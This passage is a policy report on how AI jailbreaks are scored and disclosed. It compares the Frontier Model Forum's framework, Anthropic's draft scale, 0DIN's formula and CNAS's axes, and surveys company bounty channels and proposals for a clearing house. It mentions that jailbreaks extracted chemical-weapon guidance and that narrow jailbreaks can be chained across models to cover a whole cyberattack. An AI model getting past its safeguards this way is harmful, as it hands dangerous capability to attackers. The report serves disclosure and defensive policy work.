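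Public comment might fix this sort of problem. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework in the meantime. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum also plans to test the framework on different jailbreaks.

### A baseline that rivals can move

Measuring a jailbreak's gain over existing tools directs effort towards the jailbreaks that change what attackers can do. It also makes old ratings hard to compare with new ones, since a jailbreak that rates 3 in 2026 may rate 0 in 2028 if existing tools improve. The Frontier Model Forum knew of this difficulty before it wrote the framework. Its *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) described the choice of baseline as an open question and said companies might need a common practice. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) added that a capability that is advanced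 today may later become commonplace for defenders.

A more serious problem is that the existing tools include rival companies' models, whose safeguards differ widely, as FAR.AI's leaderboard showed. One company's weak safeguards can therefore lower the ratings of jailbreaks against other companies' models. If anyone can get a piece of malware from a poorly guarded model, a jailbreak that gets it from a well-guarded one may score 0.

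Suppose two companies release equally capable models in the same week, and one jailbreak works on both. Each company can point to the other's model as an existing tool and rate the gain at 0, although attackers had nothing comparable a week earlier. A rival scoring system from 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI models, treats the same situation in the opposite way. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* uses the formula

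score = 10 × (0.25 × V + 0.15 × M + 0.3 × R + 0.3 × F)

V is the share of companies whose models the technique works on, M is the share of models, R is the share of forbidden subjects it can be adapted to, and F is how faithfully the answers deliver what the attacker asked for. A technique that works on three of five companies, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with 80% fidelity, scores 6.95. Each additional company raises the score. But the formula has no term for what attackers could already do, so a jailbreak that produces only tutorial material can score nearly as high as one that produces new weapons.

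Raters could combine the strengths of both approaches by excluding from the baseline anything attackers can reach only through another unfixed jailbreak, and by recording the date and the tools they compared. This record would also let others repeat the comparison later.

### Companies rating their own failures

Both frameworks leave the first score to judgement, usually that of the company that built the filter. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have a reason to understate severity because they like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testing. Anthropic's ban on lowering a score gives less protection than it seems to, because it applies only to the finished total, and a company that scores capability gain at 0 never reaches a total.

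In the Amazon case, Anthropic ran the comparison with weaker models itself. Nothing suggests its answer was wrong, but a government deciding whether to take a model offline will want someone else to check. CNAS proposes that two US agencies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, set up a standing process for such checks. They would reproduce each reported jailbreak and its variants, which could have settled the question in June, then test the jailbreak on models from across the industry and rate it.

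CNAS's four axes are universality, depth, unlocks (how dangerous the released material is) and diffusion (how many people can get the jailbreak). Depth, which has no direct counterpart in the other two schemes, separates jailbreaks that work for one answer from those that last through a conversation or a long agent task. This difference matters a great deal for cyberattacks. According to Kumari, Microsoft prefers to judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access, rather than by the technique alone. That suits a company responding to an attack on its agent, but a developer triaging a new report usually has no consequences to judge yet.

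### Small jailbreaks that add up

An attack on a company's network takes several steps, and a separate jailbreak might get a model to help with each one. Three narrow jailbreaks could each get a low rating even though together they cover the whole attack. Anthropic's draft lets raters raise a score for this reason, but to notice the connection they need a list of every unfixed jailbreak. Jailbreaks rated CJS-0 are the most likely to drop off that list.

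The pieces can also come from different models, as in the attacks that testers completed with Fable 5.1 and a weaker model. If two companies each rate only their own model's contribution, both may miss a serious jailbreak. Someone who receives reports from both is more likely to notice it.

Both frameworks also cover only cybersecurity, where capability gain is unusually easy to test. Anthropic could give the same code to eight other models and see whether their exploits worked. Nobody can responsibly compare two sets of instructions for a biological weapon by following them, so a biological version of the scale would have to rely much more on expert opinion.

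### Where a researcher can send a jailbreak

What someone should do after finding a jailbreak depends on the company and the subject. Barton-Cooper and Gleave surveyed the options in August 2026, and Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) sets out the terms of one.

| Channel | What it accepts | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's bug bounty | Universal jailbreaks in biology, from accepted applicants | Up to $35,000; confidentiality agreement |
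| Anthropic's cyber programme | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, from anyone | No payment; publication once timing is agreed |
| OpenAI's bug bounties | Jailbreaks in biology and related fields, from accepted applicants | Payment; confidentiality agreement |
| Google | Complaints about an answer, through buttons in the product | No way to describe the technique; no promise of action |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Email to a safety address | No set process |

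Meta, Google and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google says it does so because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, since methods like rapid response can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

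Anthropic's bug bounty gives participants free access to a version of its latest model, protected by the same classifiers that the public faces. Participants must get the model to give detailed answers to a set of harmful questions that Anthropic supplies. Anthropic decides what to pay, using an internal scoring guide and its "sole criteria and discretion". Participants may say that the programme exists and that they took part, but they may not describe any jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it.

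In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* for ordinary security flaws, Anthropic asks anyone who finds a flaw affecting several AI services to report it separately to each company. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the agreements for jailbreaks leave it unclear whether a participant may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic expressly allows such warnings in its newer cyber programme.

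Researchers outside these programmes also face some legal risk. Testing a model for harmful answers breaks most companies' terms of use. Many companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who look for security flaws in good faith, but it may not cover jailbreaks if the company has excluded them from its security programme.

Governments mostly depend on companies to pass on reports of jailbreaks. In June, Anthropic promised to notify the relevant US officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and to share its fixes so that they can test them. It has not tied "significant" to a level on its scale. Anthropic is also setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock, and says it will begin countermeasures immediately for the most severe cases, such as a jailbreak that someone is using to cripple a power grid. In March 2025, the Forum arranged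 an agreement for companies to share information with one another, but outsiders can't see how much its members use it.

### The argument that disclosure is broken

Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that jailbreak reporting fails in three ways. Many companies have no proper channel for reports, most existing channels require researchers to sign a confidentiality agreement, and each company grades reports against its own unpublished standard. Researchers who won't sign can publish the jailbreak, which helps criminals, or keep quiet to no one's benefit. Some companies may even prefer not to receive reports, since legal scholars have warned that a written record of a model's dangers could help someone who later sues the developer for negligence.

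Under Anthropic's draft rating scale, a jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores 0 for discoverability. A confidentiality agreement can therefore lower a jailbreak's rating, even though it doesn't stop a criminal from finding the same technique independently.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask companies for four changes straight away:

- confidentiality agreements that cover prompts and harmful answers, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set delay, and let them inform governments and other affected companies
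- a published standard for judging severity, ideally with appeals to an independent expert
- channels that stay open all year and cover every serious kind of harm
- regular sharing of jailbreaks and repairs between companies

In the longer term, they want an independent clearing house. It would vet the people who submit jailbreaks, grade each report by a common standard, and tell every affected company and the relevant governments at the same time. After a limited period for repairs, it would help the finder publish, pay them a reward from a fund supplied by the companies, and release figures on how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the repairs took. The clearing house would be modelled on CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool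 that sends reports about AI models into CERT/CC's process, but it works only if companies choose to respond.

Barton-Cooper finds jailbreaks, and Gleave runs an organisation that companies and governments hire to test models, so both have direct experience of the problem and a stake in it. Their work may also make them readier to see company secrecy as a way of protecting reputations. The quoted terms support them on at least one point, because a ban on ever describing a fixed jailbreak, even in outline, goes beyond what a company needs while it prepares a fix.

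Companies have good reasons for some secrecy. A working jailbreak is dangerous from the moment someone posts it, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept. Reports can also reveal details of the classifiers, and the test questions in a biology bounty may point to what a weapon-maker needs to know. The Forum likewise has experts review everything it publishes on AI and cyber threats because the publications can create security risks, according to its page on the *AI-Cyber Workstream*. A clearing house would have to store working jailbreaks for every major model in one place, making it an attractive target for thieves.

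The disclosure process used for software also fits jailbreaks imperfectly. Delaying publication works well for software because a patch usually removes the flaw, though attackers can still exploit it on unpatched machines. A company that hosts its own model can update the filter for all users at once, so a shorter delay might be enough. But the same jailbreak may still work on a competitor's model, or on an open model that nobody can recall. Companies could publish each jailbreak's severity and how long the fix took as soon as it is in place, and keep the exact prompts private until other companies have fixed their models too.
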